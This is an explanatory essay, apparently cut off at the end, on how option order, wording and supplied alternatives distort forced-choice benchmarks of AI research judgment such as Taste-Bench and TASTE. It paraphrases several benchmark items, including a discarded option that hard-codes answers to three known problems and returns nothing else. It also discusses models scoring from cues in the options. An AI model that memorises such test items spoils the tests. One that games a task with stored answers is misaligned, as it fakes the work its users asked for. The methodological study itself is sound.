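# Option order, wording and supplied alternatives in forced-choice tests of AI research judgment

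## What a forced-choice research probe measures

A forced-choice research probe tests the research judgment of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The evaluator gives a model a description of a research project up to a certain moment, called the decision point, and hides everything after it. The model must then pick one of two or more directions the project could take next. Each direction is an option, and an option's content is what it proposes, regardless of its place in the list or the letter in front of it. The evaluator scores the pick against an answer key, which is whatever the test's designers count as the right pick.

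Such tests are recent. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tasteful Agent* that AI agents, models that work through many steps with little human direction, now take machine-learning projects from idea to paper. Along the way, they have to decide which hypothesis to test and which experiment to run next. Researchers often call the ability to make such decisions well "research taste", and most of the tests have "taste" in their names, including two that are easy to confuse. Taste-Bench, by Pan and colleagues, draws its questions from records of agents at work, while TASTE, by a different group, consists of pairs of AI safety research proposals.

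### Why evaluators ask for a pick

A bad research decision often looks reasonable when someone makes it. In a software example from Pan and colleagues, a clean implementation and a hasty one pass the same tests on the day an agent writes them, and the clean one's advantage appears only when later changes are easier to make. By then the agent may have spent much of its budget. The final result also depends on both the decision and everything else in the run, such as how well the agent carried the decision out.

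An alternative is to run the experiments a model proposes and see what they produce. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has the tested model design experiments on a fixed research problem, while a separate coding agent implements them and reports back. Every model gets the same coding agent, which takes execution skill out of the comparison, but the test is slow. It has eight tasks, and each run continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

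Other tests score a model's judgment against what researchers later cite or publish. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes TastyBench, in which a model compares the core ideas of papers two at a time. The test compares the resulting ranking of 38 papers with their citation velocity, the rate at which they gathered citations. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has models write their own proposals from the literature available in 2025 and measures how closely these match what the same research communities published in 2026. Both tests can be scored only after time has passed, and citations are also a problem because they partly reflect the authors' visibility and the venue's prestige.

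In a forced-choice probe, a model picks between two written research directions, and its score is the rate at which its picks agree with an answer key. A full pass through Taste-Bench, with every question in two orders, takes 1,004 answers from a model and no experiments, because the slow work was done earlier to produce the key. What the probe measures therefore depends on where its key came from.

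### One question in full

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, built their probe from recent machine-learning papers. One of their questions concerns a project on search agents for biomedicine. The model learns that it is an AI research assistant helping to decide the project's next direction and that it should think step by step. It then receives the goal, which is to build an environment where agents learn, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers and reasoning over them. Four findings follow:

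- Agents with this training did better than a baseline that only retrieved documents and answered from them. For a small model the gains were 9.6 points on the project's own dataset and 5.5 on a standard biomedical test. For a larger one they were 14.5 and 9.3.
- Short factual questions with checkable answers could serve as training data, and an automatic process produced 54,907 of them.
- The trained agents planned their searches, reasoned before retrieving anything, and verified answers they already had.
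- Rewording the questions, so that matching keywords no longer sufficed, made them harder. The agent scored 57.2% on questions without rewording and 44.9% on reworded ones.

The model must now say which direction the project should pursue next. In paraphrase, the options are these:

- **A.** Give the agents the tools and information that working scientists use, such as a way to follow citations from paper to paper and some measure of how reliable a source is.
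- **B.** Let subject experts approve, revise or redirect the agents' decisions, so that the system becomes more reliable and fits better with how scientists work.

The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a single letter. Option A is the future work recommended in the biomedical paper. Option B comes from another paper on a similar subject. Trehan and Chopra then ask the question again with the options swapped.

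A is not obviously the better choice. The four findings don't cover the reliability of sources or expert oversight. A thoughtful researcher could defend either option, so the question is a reasonable way to test preference but a doubtful way to test whether an answer is correct.

### Three answer keys

Trehan and Chopra use the authors' stated choice as the answer key, Taste-Bench uses the recorded outcomes of agent runs, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preference of experts. The designs and main scores are as follows.

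| Probe | Questions | Right pick | Main scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra | 80 pairs of directions, from 19 papers | The direction the paper's authors recommended | 45.0% to 67.5% across eight models | 25% |
| Taste-Bench, by Pan and colleagues | 502 decision points from agent runs | The direction with the better recorded outcome | 59.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models | 25% |
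| TASTE, by Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of AI safety proposals | The proposal an experienced researcher preferred | About 41% to 60%, with Fable 5 the best; researchers at an estimated 77% | 50% |

The best scores on Taste-Bench and TASTE are almost identical, but the two tests have different chance levels. Pan and colleagues count a Taste-Bench question as correct only if the model picks the right option in both orders, which a guessing model does 25% of the time. Baig and colleagues average TASTE scores over the two orders, so a guessing model scores 50%. A score of 60% is therefore 35 points above chance on Taste-Bench but only 10 points above it on TASTE.

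High scores on other tests do not carry over to TASTE. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both are at the frontier on general agent tests and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on Taste-Bench.

#### The authors' stated choice

Trehan and Chopra started their answer key with 41 papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the stated end of the tested models' training data. This lowers the chance that the models were trained on the answers but does not rule this out. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, findings and recommendations for future work. For the competing option, Trehan and Chopra took recommendations from the five most similar papers and kept those that Sonnet 4.5 judged both distinct from the original authors' plans and plausible as a next step. After a manual review, 19 papers remained.

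A match with this key shows that the model would have taken the direction that the project's authors, who knew the project better than anyone, said they wanted to take. A mismatch is much harder to interpret because the competing option is a real recommendation by other scientists, selected for its plausibility, and Trehan and Chopra concede that it could be the better direction. They therefore report "author alignment" rather than accuracy. Consistent with this, the ten people in their small pilot, most of them without a research degree, showed only a modest preference for the authors' direction, choosing it in 61.1% of 95 definite answers on 23 of the pairs.

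Authors also do not always do what they write. A future-work paragraph may list what they intend to try next, what they would like others to try, or what they expect a reviewer to ask for. Trehan and Chopra themselves would like later versions to use richer evidence, such as records of how experts steer a project.

#### The recorded outcome

Taste-Bench seems closer to a test of who was right, since its answer key depends on what happened. Pan and colleagues find decision points in two ways. In the parallel construction, two attempts at the same task start equivalently and then diverge, and one succeeds while the other fails. In the detour construction, a single agent tries one direction, runs into an observed failure, and completes the task by taking another. The record shown in the question ends just before the two attempts diverge, or just before the single agent takes the direction it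 later abandons.

The questions come from 2,677 runs on software engineering tasks and 1,132 runs on AI research tasks. A generator model proposed 4,657 decision points, and 10.8% passed the filters, one of which removes questions that other models can all answer from the wording of the options alone. Of the 502 that remain, 390 concern engineering and 112 concern research. The headline figure gives the two groups equal weight, so readers interested in research judgment need the separate score for the 112 research questions.

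Pan and colleagues define the better direction as the one with the larger expected outcome, E[*U* | *h*, *c*], where *h* is the record up to the decision point, *c* is one of the two directions (*c*₁ or *c*₂), and *U* measures how well a run turns out. This expectation is an average over all the ways the run might continue. Nobody can observe that average, so the answer key instead marks the direction whose actual continuation did better, which for most purposes means comparing one continuation of each.

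Using outcomes to label the better direction can produce wrong labels when luck plays a part. Suppose one direction succeeds in 60% of runs and the other in 40%. If we run each once and keep only the cases where exactly one succeeds, the better direction succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the worse one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so about three in ten of these labels would be wrong. Pan and colleagues try to remove such cases by having several judge models read the full record, including the outcome, and keeping a question only if all of them agree with its label. This should help a good deal with failures unrelated to the decision, though judges who know the outcome may see it as more inevitable than it was.

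The human check has the same limit. Two reviewers looked at 100 sampled questions, and after they read summaries of what followed, 170 of their 172 definite judgments agreed with the key. This is good evidence that the records support the labels, but no evidence that a careful person could have foreseen the better direction. Some of the questions a model gets wrong may have required information that did not yet exist.

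In a detour, the agent tried the direction that worked only after seeing another one fail, and it may have worked partly because of what the agent learned from that failure. We therefore can't tell from the recorded success how the same direction would have gone if the agent had taken it first.

#### The preference of experts

Much of AI safety research has no test to pass and no recorded outcome to consult, so TASTE uses human judgment instead. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions of the kind that might start a project. The proposals are therefore judged before there are any results. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

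A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer for the pair. The criteria were strict because, before discussion and across all levels of confidence, the researchers' preferences agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments after discussion, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further.

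The 77% estimate for human researchers should be interpreted with care. In many pairs the two proposals answered different starting questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the key, and checked which proposal scored higher. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs. Their shorter account of the work also gives a more usual measure, which compares the key only with researchers who scored both proposals. This measure gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The researchers in both measures had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models could not do, so the gap between 60% and 77% is not purely a difference in individual judgment.

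Scoring against an expert key shows whether a model would give the same verdict as experienced people when they feel sure, which is useful if the model is to stand in for their feedback. It doesn't show whether the preferred proposal would have produced better research, because the labels aren't based on experimental results. A model that rightly preferred a proposal the researcher had underrated would be marked wrong. Baig and colleagues also acknowledge that ten researchers from two organizations may not represent the field.

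### Three kinds of artifact

A model's choice can match or miss even a perfect answer key for reasons unrelated to research. An artifact is any part of the score that comes from how the evaluator posed the question rather than from the model's assessment of the project.

Some artifacts come from the order and labels of the options. Position bias is a tendency to pick the option in a certain place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to pick the option with a certain letter or other marker, regardless of what the option says. In the biomedical question, a model with either bias might choose the citation tools when they are listed first as option A, then choose expert oversight when that takes their place.

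Wording can have a similar effect even when the order is fixed. A model may favor an option because it is longer or more specific, or because it repeats phrases from the project description. If the evaluator had mentioned "biomedical papers" in the authors' option and described the other in general terms, a model could have matched the phrase to the project's goal and chosen correctly without evaluating either plan.

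The remaining artifact comes from supplied alternatives, which are options that the evaluator wrote and the tested model did not propose. It is present even when the options are perfectly balanced. Supplied alternatives limit the model to the evaluator's ideas, and they can also give it a good idea that it would not have had. A model that would have started by investigating why rewording lowered the biomedical agent's score by 12 points can only answer A or B, and the evaluator then treats that answer as the model's view of what the project should do next.

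## Writing the options and the question without giving away the answer

An evaluator who writes both options usually knows which one is right, and the wording can reveal it. The right option may be longer or more precise about the step that mattered, while the wrong one may sound a little careless. The rest of the prompt can also push the model toward one option.

### Cues in an option's text

These are the main cues to look for, with a rule against each:

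| Cue | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | One option lists steps and settings, the other only an aim | Give both a similar length and the same level of detail |
| Praise or blame | "A robust design" against "a quick fix" | Remove judgments from both |
| Hedging | One option "might try" something, the other "tests" it | Use the same degree of confidence |
| Predicted score | "This should lower the error to 2%" | Describe the action and leave out the forecast |
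| Stated benefit | Only one option explains what it is good for | Give a benefit for both or for neither |
| Overlap with the context | One option repeats phrases from the project's goal | Measure how close each option is to the context |
| Hindsight | One option names the fault that later caused the failure | Use only what the record shows at the decision point |
| Machine-written style | A model wrote one option and a person the other | Have the same writer produce both |

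Pan and colleagues put most of these rules into their instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol, the generator model that reads finished agent runs and writes the Taste-Bench options. The generator must describe each direction briefly and neutrally, keep the two descriptions equally specific and similar in tone, and leave out scores and outcomes. It may not include a forecast that settles the choice mechanically, such as a claim that one direction will give a lower loss (a measure of a model's error). For detours, Pan and colleagues also ban words such as "correctly", "better" and "should", and any error message or file name that would identify the right option by itself. If the generator can't word both options neutrally, it must reject the decision point.

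Both options must be directions that a competent engineer might take at that moment, because neutral wording doesn't help when one is obviously bad. For example, an option to keep calling a program that the record has just shown to be missing would fail this rule. According to the instructions, implausible options are the most common reason for discarding a detour question later.

The weak point is that the generator has access to the outcome when it fills in one field for the good choice and another for the bad one. The automatic checks cover its quotations from the record and the order of events, but not its wording, which could give away the answer.

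One released question shows how hindsight can end up in the options. An agent must pass login settings from a server to Element Web, a chat application. The right option selects the five fields that the application needs, while the wrong one assigns the whole block of settings. The right option has 42 words and the wrong one 31, and only the right one warns against carrying over a "state marker". That marker is part of why the attempt that took the wrong option failed its hidden tests. Selecting five fields already leaves the marker out, so the generator could have dropped the warning without changing the plan.

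TASTE avoids this particular problem, because the model that wrote its proposals couldn't know which of them the researchers would prefer.

Trehan and Chopra had a different problem because their options came from different papers, whose authors wrote in different styles. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every recommendation as a single sentence about the proposed action, keeping the original terms where possible but dropping the names of specific methods and datasets. They also required the competing option to have between 0.75 and 1.25 times as many words as the authors' option.

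The biomedical question easily meets the length rule, with 22 words for the citation-tools option and 24 for expert oversight. But the expert-oversight option ends with claimed benefits, more reliability and a better fit with scientific practice, while the citation-tools option includes none. A model might choose expert oversight because that option comes with a reason, and a length limit wouldn't prevent this.

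The rewriting may also have introduced a cue. Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each recommendation with the research goal of its source paper as context. For the authors' option, that is the goal the tested model later reads, but for the competing option it is another paper's goal. This could make the wording of the authors' option closer to the project description.

### Overlap with the project description

Trehan and Chopra checked how close each option was to the research context. They used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and a measure of shared words. On the embedding measure, the authors' options had an average similarity to the context of 0.48, compared with 0.40 for the competing options. The authors' option was closer in 64 of the 80 pairs.

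They conclude that similarity doesn't reliably separate the options, since the average gap of 0.08 is small next to its spread of 0.09. But only the direction of the gap matters in a two-option question. A program that always picked the closer option would match the authors 80% of the time in both orders, because it ignores order, while the best of the eight models scored 67.5%.

Trehan and Chopra point out that none of the models reached 80%, which rules out relying on similarity alone but not relying on it partly. Their counts allow a better check. The eight models chose the competing option in both orders in 169 cases. This happened in 130 of 512 cases (25%) on the 64 questions where the authors' option was closer to the context, and in 39 of 128 cases (30%) on the other 16 questions. If similarity had a strong influence on the models, we would expect a much larger difference.

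A realistic aim is to select competing options so that the correct option is closer to the context in wording about half the time. An evaluator shouldn't try to remove all overlap, because a direction that suits a project will naturally share some of its vocabulary. If the options can't be balanced this way, the evaluator can report what the "pick the closer option" rule would score.

### What the Taste-Bench filter removed

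Rules for writing can fail without anyone noticing, so Pan and colleagues added a choices-only test. Four judge models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3) each tried to pick the better option from the two descriptions, without seeing the research situation. If all four were right, Pan and colleagues discarded the question.

The filter removed 1,080 of the 1,809 questions that had passed the generator's rules, or 60%, leaving 729. If the four judges had guessed independently, all four would have been right on 1 question in 16, and the filter would have removed only about 113. This comparison somewhat overstates the leak, because language models often share preferences. If the four judges always agreed but their preferences were unrelated to the answer key, the filter would remove half of the questions.

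Each judge's accuracy is better evidence. On the proposed engineering questions from parallel attempts, the judges were right between 75.6% and 85.8% of the time without seeing the task or the record, compared with 50% for guessing. For this group at least, the options revealed a lot about the answer, even though the generator had strict instructions to keep them neutral.

One of the discarded questions comes from an earlier pass over research runs. The task was to build a program that uses the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to solve programming problems, and to solve as many unseen problems as possible. In paraphrase, the options were:

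- **A.** Recognize the three problems already solved, return stored answers for those, and return nothing for any other problem.
- **B.** Keep the general program, which identifies the type of each problem and prompts the model with examples of that type.

All four judges chose B. They didn't need the task description, because the options make it clear that the program has to solve programming problems and that A would leave nearly all of them unanswered.

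Better wording wouldn't fix this question. A vaguer version of A, such as "use the verified solutions where they exist", would hide the flaw by leaving out what the program does with every other problem. The evaluator would need a different competing option that has some evidence in the record, perhaps another way of prompting the model.

### What choices-only success shows

The judges reasoned soundly about the stored answers, so it is odd to call their success a trick. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results in multiple-choice tests. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models shown only the options significantly beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer in 11 of its 12 comparisons. The paper took this as a sign that models may be using flaws in the tests, and recommended producing right and wrong options by the same method.

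There is now stronger evidence that the options can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to find the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test with questions from human exams, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version for which a language model wrote additional wrong options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. Mixing options from different writers seems to leave a pattern that a model can learn.

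Their most relevant result for the Taste-Bench filter comes from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of it. Models simply given the options in a prompt did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which suggested the cleaning had worked. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The Taste-Bench judges also worked from a prompt, without training, so their failure to find a cue doesn't show that there is none to learn.

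In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that models given only the answer options often succeed by inferring the missing question. They examined 180 written explanations from three models answering school science questions this way. The models recalled facts, ruled out false statements and guessed the question, although they sometimes used shallow cues. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then picked the right answer, but only 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as soft evidence.

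They also describe a question with a shallow cue in its options. It asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly picked the engine from the options alone, because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. After the engine was replaced with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer that way.

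*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a procedure. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the missing question. A question counts as flawed only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% met this stricter definition. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of the comparisons between guessed and real questions, so the 6% is approximate.

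A model's success at guessing the question from the options is less reassuring in a research probe than in an exam. The probe's final question is always what the project should do next, so the missing part is the project itself. A model that correctly reconstructs the project from two options has shown general knowledge, but it hasn't weighed this project's results.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A question that a model can answer without the evidence in front of it is poor support for the claim that the model uses that evidence, whether or not the cue is shallow. But general knowledge is part of the ability to choose sensible next steps. If the evaluator wants to measure that ability, rejecting the stored answers counts as good judgment, and a test with no questions answerable from general knowledge is harder than the work it represents. It therefore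 makes sense to publish the scores before and after filtering, along with the choices-only score.

Training a control model on the questions and options alone is a stricter test than prompting one with them. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 research decisions by rule and trained two copies of the same small model on them. One copy saw the full research situation, including hypotheses, experiments and evidence, and scored 89.4% on new cases. The other saw only the research question, the decision question and the options, and scored 27.8%. Guessing would score about 30%, given the number of options in each of the ten decision types, so the second copy had learned nothing useful from the options.

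Evaluators should hope for this result, but it was easier to achieve here because most of the options are fixed labels, such as "continue" or "abandon", rather than plans that someone had to describe. Even when the options don't give away the answer, the answer key may not be meaningful. On 60 cases from an earlier version, another model's answers matched the rule-based labels only 25% of the time, about the same as guessing.

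### Whether the surviving questions mislead

Removing questions that judges answer correctly from the choices alone can create the opposite problem. Suppose all four judges prefer whichever option sounds more thorough, and this option is usually right. The filter removes the questions where they are right, leaving those where the more thorough-sounding option is wrong. A model with the same preference will then do worse on the remaining questions than one that guesses at random.

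This happens to a small degree even when the judges guess at random. Four guessers can be right or wrong in 16 equally likely combinations, and the filter removes the one in which all are right. Each guesser is then right in 7 of the remaining 15, or 47%. On the released parallel engineering questions, the judges' choices-only accuracy ranged from 34.7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 63.7% for GPT-4.1. Llama is well below 47%, so the options in this group tend to lead that model to the wrong answer. The other three judges scored above 50%.

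Another possible sign comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which Pan and colleagues tested before training it on Taste-Bench questions. It averaged 42.7% over the two orders of the 390 engineering questions, where guessing gives 50%. But Pan and colleagues count a response as wrong if they can't extract an answer from it, and they don't report how many such responses this model gave. If the model was guessing whenever it did answer, the score could be explained by about 15% of its responses being without an extractable answer.

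This effect can be large. Over the whole benchmark, 346 of Grok 4.20 Reasoning's 1,004 responses (34%) were correct, but 459 had no readable answer. Of the 545 readable responses, 63% were correct.

Qwen's results also support this explanation indirectly. Qwen was right in both orders on 117 questions, and its average implies that it was right in only one order on 99 and in neither on 174. Pan and colleagues also scored it by adding up, over the two orders, how strongly its probabilities favored each option. By this method, it preferred the right option on 207 questions, or 53%. If it had really chosen the wrong option both times on all 174, and its probabilities had matched the letters it gave, it could have reached 207 only by preferring the right option on 90 of the 99 questions it got right in one order. It seems more likely that many of the 174 included unreadable answers.

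So Qwen's 42.7% is weak evidence that the questions mislead. The results of Claude Opus 5, which gave no unreadable answers, are stronger evidence. Of the 266 engineering questions built from detours, it answered 94 correctly in both orders. Its choice changed with the order on only 51 questions in the entire benchmark, so it chose the wrong option in both orders on at least 121 of the 266.

The wording filter could have caused this, but so could the detour construction. The wrong option in a detour is the direction another agent took first, so every wrong option is one that a model had already chosen. Running Opus 5 on the options alone would help separate the explanations. If it still prefers the wrong ones, the options themselves cause the preference, and if the preference disappears, it comes from the record.

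A question whose options suggest one answer while the record supports the other can stay in the benchmark, because it is a good test of whether a model uses the record. But evaluators should report results on these questions separately, because a benchmark with many of them will understate the ability of models that have sensible general preferences.

Training on filtered questions needs the same check. After Pan and colleagues trained Qwen on half of the engineering questions, it preferred the right option on 287 of the 390 questions (74%), always on tasks it hadn't trained on. The gain may reflect better judgment, but the same generator wrote the options in both halves, so the model could also have learned patterns in the generator's writing. A choices-only run of the trained model would show how much of the gain remains without the record.

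### The text around the options

Trehan and Chopra tested whether the rest of the prompt mattered by changing one part at a time. They reran the 169 cases in which a model had chosen the competing option in both orders, using four different prompts. The "different final question" prompt asked which option was the better next move for the project, instead of which direction the project should pursue next.

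| Change to the prompt | Cases | Same pick in both orders | Pick now depends on order | Switched to the authors' option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research-assistant role | 169 | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| No research goal | 169 | 66.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% |
| Different final question | 169 | 80.5% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Predict what the authors would choose | 157 | 72.6% | 20.4% | 7.0% |

The last row has fewer cases because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. Most picks stayed the same, and most of the others became unstable rather than switching to the authors' option. Trehan and Chopra conclude that the prompt affects how consistently a model chooses more than which direction it prefers.

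However, they don't report repeating the test with the original prompt, so it is hard to say how much effect the changes had. They selected these cases because the picks had been stable once, and some will have been stable by luck. A model with no preference chooses the competing option in both orders a quarter of the time. If we select those cases and ask again with the same prompt, it will choose the competing option in both orders in only a quarter of them.

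Real models are steadier than that, but they don't always repeat their answers. Trehan and Chopra used temperature 0, the setting that makes output as repeatable as possible, but in their three-option pilot, models gave the same answer across samples on only 45.7% to 91.4% of the questions. If a model repeats each answer 90% of the time, both answers in a pair will hold in 81% of cases. Trehan and Chopra found the same percentage with the different final question, so that change may have had no effect.

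The differences between the rows are more informative, because the same selection applies to each. Removing the research goal changed more picks than rephrasing the final question, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, which kept 47.4% of its picks without the goal and 68.4% with the rephrased question. This is somewhat reassuring, since the goal should affect the decision. The experiment leaves out the 350 cases in which models had stably chosen the authors' option, so it can't show whether a different prompt would raise or lower the overall score.

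Asking a model to predict the authors' choice also changes the task. In one question, a system for assisting scientists sent requests to the right component 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 first chose the competing option, which concerned long tasks, because a 90% success rate compounds to about 35% over ten steps. When asked to predict the authors' choice, it focused on the weakest component, at only 75%, and switched to the authors' option. An evaluator who uses the authors' stated choice as the answer key should decide whether to test the model's own judgment or its ability to predict that choice.

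TASTE shows how context can mislead a model. Its proposals answer short starting questions, and Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive the models' justifications 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the starting question improved accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs, but it suggests that leaving something out is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it.

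When Baig and colleagues added researchers' earlier judgments to the prompt as examples, models often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This improved some models' scores, but it isn't the kind of judgment the benchmark is supposed to measure. Baig and colleagues settled on a prompt with the scoring guide and no examples.

### Tests to run on a draft

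The most direct test for a wording cue is to swap the two options' styles while keeping their content. In the biomedical question, the evaluator could remove the promised benefits from the expert oversight option and add similar ones to the citation tools option. If a model then switches from expert oversight to the citation tools, it was probably responding to the stated benefits. If it keeps its pick, the wording of the benefits didn't decide it. The evaluator needs to run each version in both orders so that an effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect of style.

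This test also needs a control, because any rewording can change a pick. The evaluator can reword each option without changing its style and count how many picks change. Changing the style is evidence of a style effect only if it changes more picks than that.

A language model can draft these versions, but someone who doesn't know the answer key should check that the plans haven't changed. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues asked three models to repair faulty TruthfulQA questions using 19 rules that educators apply to exam questions. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but the rewriting also introduced a new fault in more than half the questions.

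The choices-only test works best with several models that aren't under evaluation, each shown both orders. The Taste-Bench judges saw each question in one shuffled order, so a question whose wording gave the answer away could have stayed in the benchmark merely because a judge favored the first position. It is also very easy to calculate the score of a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer option.

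With a few hundred questions, an evaluator can also train a small classifier on the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did. All questions from the same project should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier might do well by recognizing the project, and the evaluator might mistake this for a general cue. Many questions can share a source. For example, Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs come from only 19 papers, and the 48 parallel research questions in Taste-Bench come from 8 tasks.

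Testing the prompt itself takes a few additional runs. The first repeats the original prompt on all questions, not only the stable ones, to measure how often picks change when the prompt doesn't. The evaluator can then test for gain-and-loss framing by describing the same consequence as a gain (expert oversight "would catch errors that the agents miss") or as a loss (without it, "errors that the agents miss would go unnoticed"). The plan and its effect are identical in both versions, so if picks change more often than in the plain repeat, the framing is affecting them.

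Evaluators can accidentally hint at a preference in a prompt, for instance by including a project summary that mentions the team is leaning toward one direction. To measure the effect of such a hint, they can run the question twice, stating in one run that the team leans toward the first direction and in the other that it leans toward the second. If a model follows the hint both times, its answer reflects the team's apparent wishes more than its own view of the project.

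## Asking for the agent's own proposals before offering any

Careful wording can keep the options from giving away the answer, but they are still the evaluator's options. A research question from Taste-Bench shows why this matters. An agent has to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, the part that turns each piece of text into numbers. The corruption raised the model's loss from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent may train on a supply of text, and it also has a smaller, undamaged model for reference. In paraphrase, Pan and colleagues offer these options:

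- **A.** Keep the corrupted table and train only that table, leaving the rest of the model fixed.
- **B.** Leave the rest of the model fixed and try a finer range of values for scaling the whole table up or down.

A is the right answer because its run reached a loss of 7.38, compared with 10.15 for B. Neither run came close to the original 2.55, so the question only tests which of two weak repairs is better. A few steps before the decision point, the agent had also listed some ideas of its own, including using the smaller model's embeddings as a guide. Neither option includes this idea, so an answer can't show whether a model would have pursued it.

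### What supplied alternatives do to an answer

Chandak and colleagues noticed that models facing a multiple-choice question typically work out their own answer first. If that answer isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one at a time. A model can therefore learn from the options that its first answer was wrong, which is information it wouldn't be given in real work.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests how much a supplied idea can help. They gave 41 software tasks to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 14.6% of them on its own. They then added notes about decisions that earlier agents had faced on the same tasks. Each note described the situation, one direction to take and one to avoid. The agent solved 39.0% of the tasks when the notes were all correct, and 33.7% when a specially trained copy of Qwen had chosen between the directions.

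Pan and colleagues credit the trained copy's better judgment for the second gain. But one direction in each pair had already worked, so some of the gain may come from having both directions listed. A test with notes that list both directions and recommend neither would help separate the two effects.

Supplied alternatives also leave things out, and people are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people how often various problems are to blame when a car fails to start. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", and assigned 7.8% of cases to "all other problems". Another group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. By the first group's estimates, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%, but it received only 14.0%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of error.

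In *The Open and Closed Question*, Schuman and Presser (1979) surveyed Americans about what they would most want in a job. Some people chose from a list of five options and others answered in their own words. More than half of the open answers fell outside the list, yet people who saw the list mostly kept to it. Schuman and Presser recommended asking an open question first and using the answers to write the list.

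The options on a list can also make a model seem to have preferences it doesn't have. Trehan and Chopra sorted research directions into five types and examined the 169 cases in which a model chose the competing option in both orders. In 23 of these, the model passed over a change to the method in favor of testing the existing method more widely, for example at a larger scale or in new domains. In another 12, it passed over a practical application for the same kind of test. These choices may not reflect a preference for scaling and generalization, because a model can only choose such a test when the competing option offers one, and Trehan and Chopra caution that they didn't adjust for how often each type was available.

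### When neither option is good

The people in Trehan and Chopra's pilot could decline to choose, whereas the models had to answer A or B. People declined in 13 of 108 responses (12.0%). Six times they said the options didn't make sense, four times that the context was unclear or insufficient, and twice that the subject was outside their expertise, and once they gave another reason. Seven of the 13 came from the same person, while five of the ten participants never declined, so the rate depends heavily on who is answering. Still, at least one person declined on 11 of the 23 pairs.

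The 12% doesn't measure how often people would have preferred a different direction, because they were invited to decline when a question was unclear, not when both options were poor. A better test offers separate answers for "neither, I would do something else", "both are equally good" and "there isn't enough information". A model that answers "neither" should also have to state what it would do instead, so that "neither" isn't an easy way to avoid a difficult question.

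Adding "neither" changes the task from finding the best option to judging whether each one is good enough. Chandak and colleagues tested a strict version of this on hard mathematics problems. A small model saw one option at a time and had to accept the right one and reject all the wrong ones. They measured how well the results agreed with whether the model could solve each problem without options, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice, 0.43 for the one-at-a-time version, and 0.97 when the model answered freely and a second model compared its answer with the correct one. Judging options separately therefore removes some of the help that a list gives, but an open question removes much more.

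In a research probe, an evaluator can ask about each direction alone, for example whether it deserves the next week of work. If a model rejects both directions and then picks A when forced to choose, the pick shows only that it ranks A above B.

### Third options and decoys

Adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if nobody picks the new one. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed this with consumer choices by adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the existing options but not than the other. The decoy drew people toward the option that beat it.

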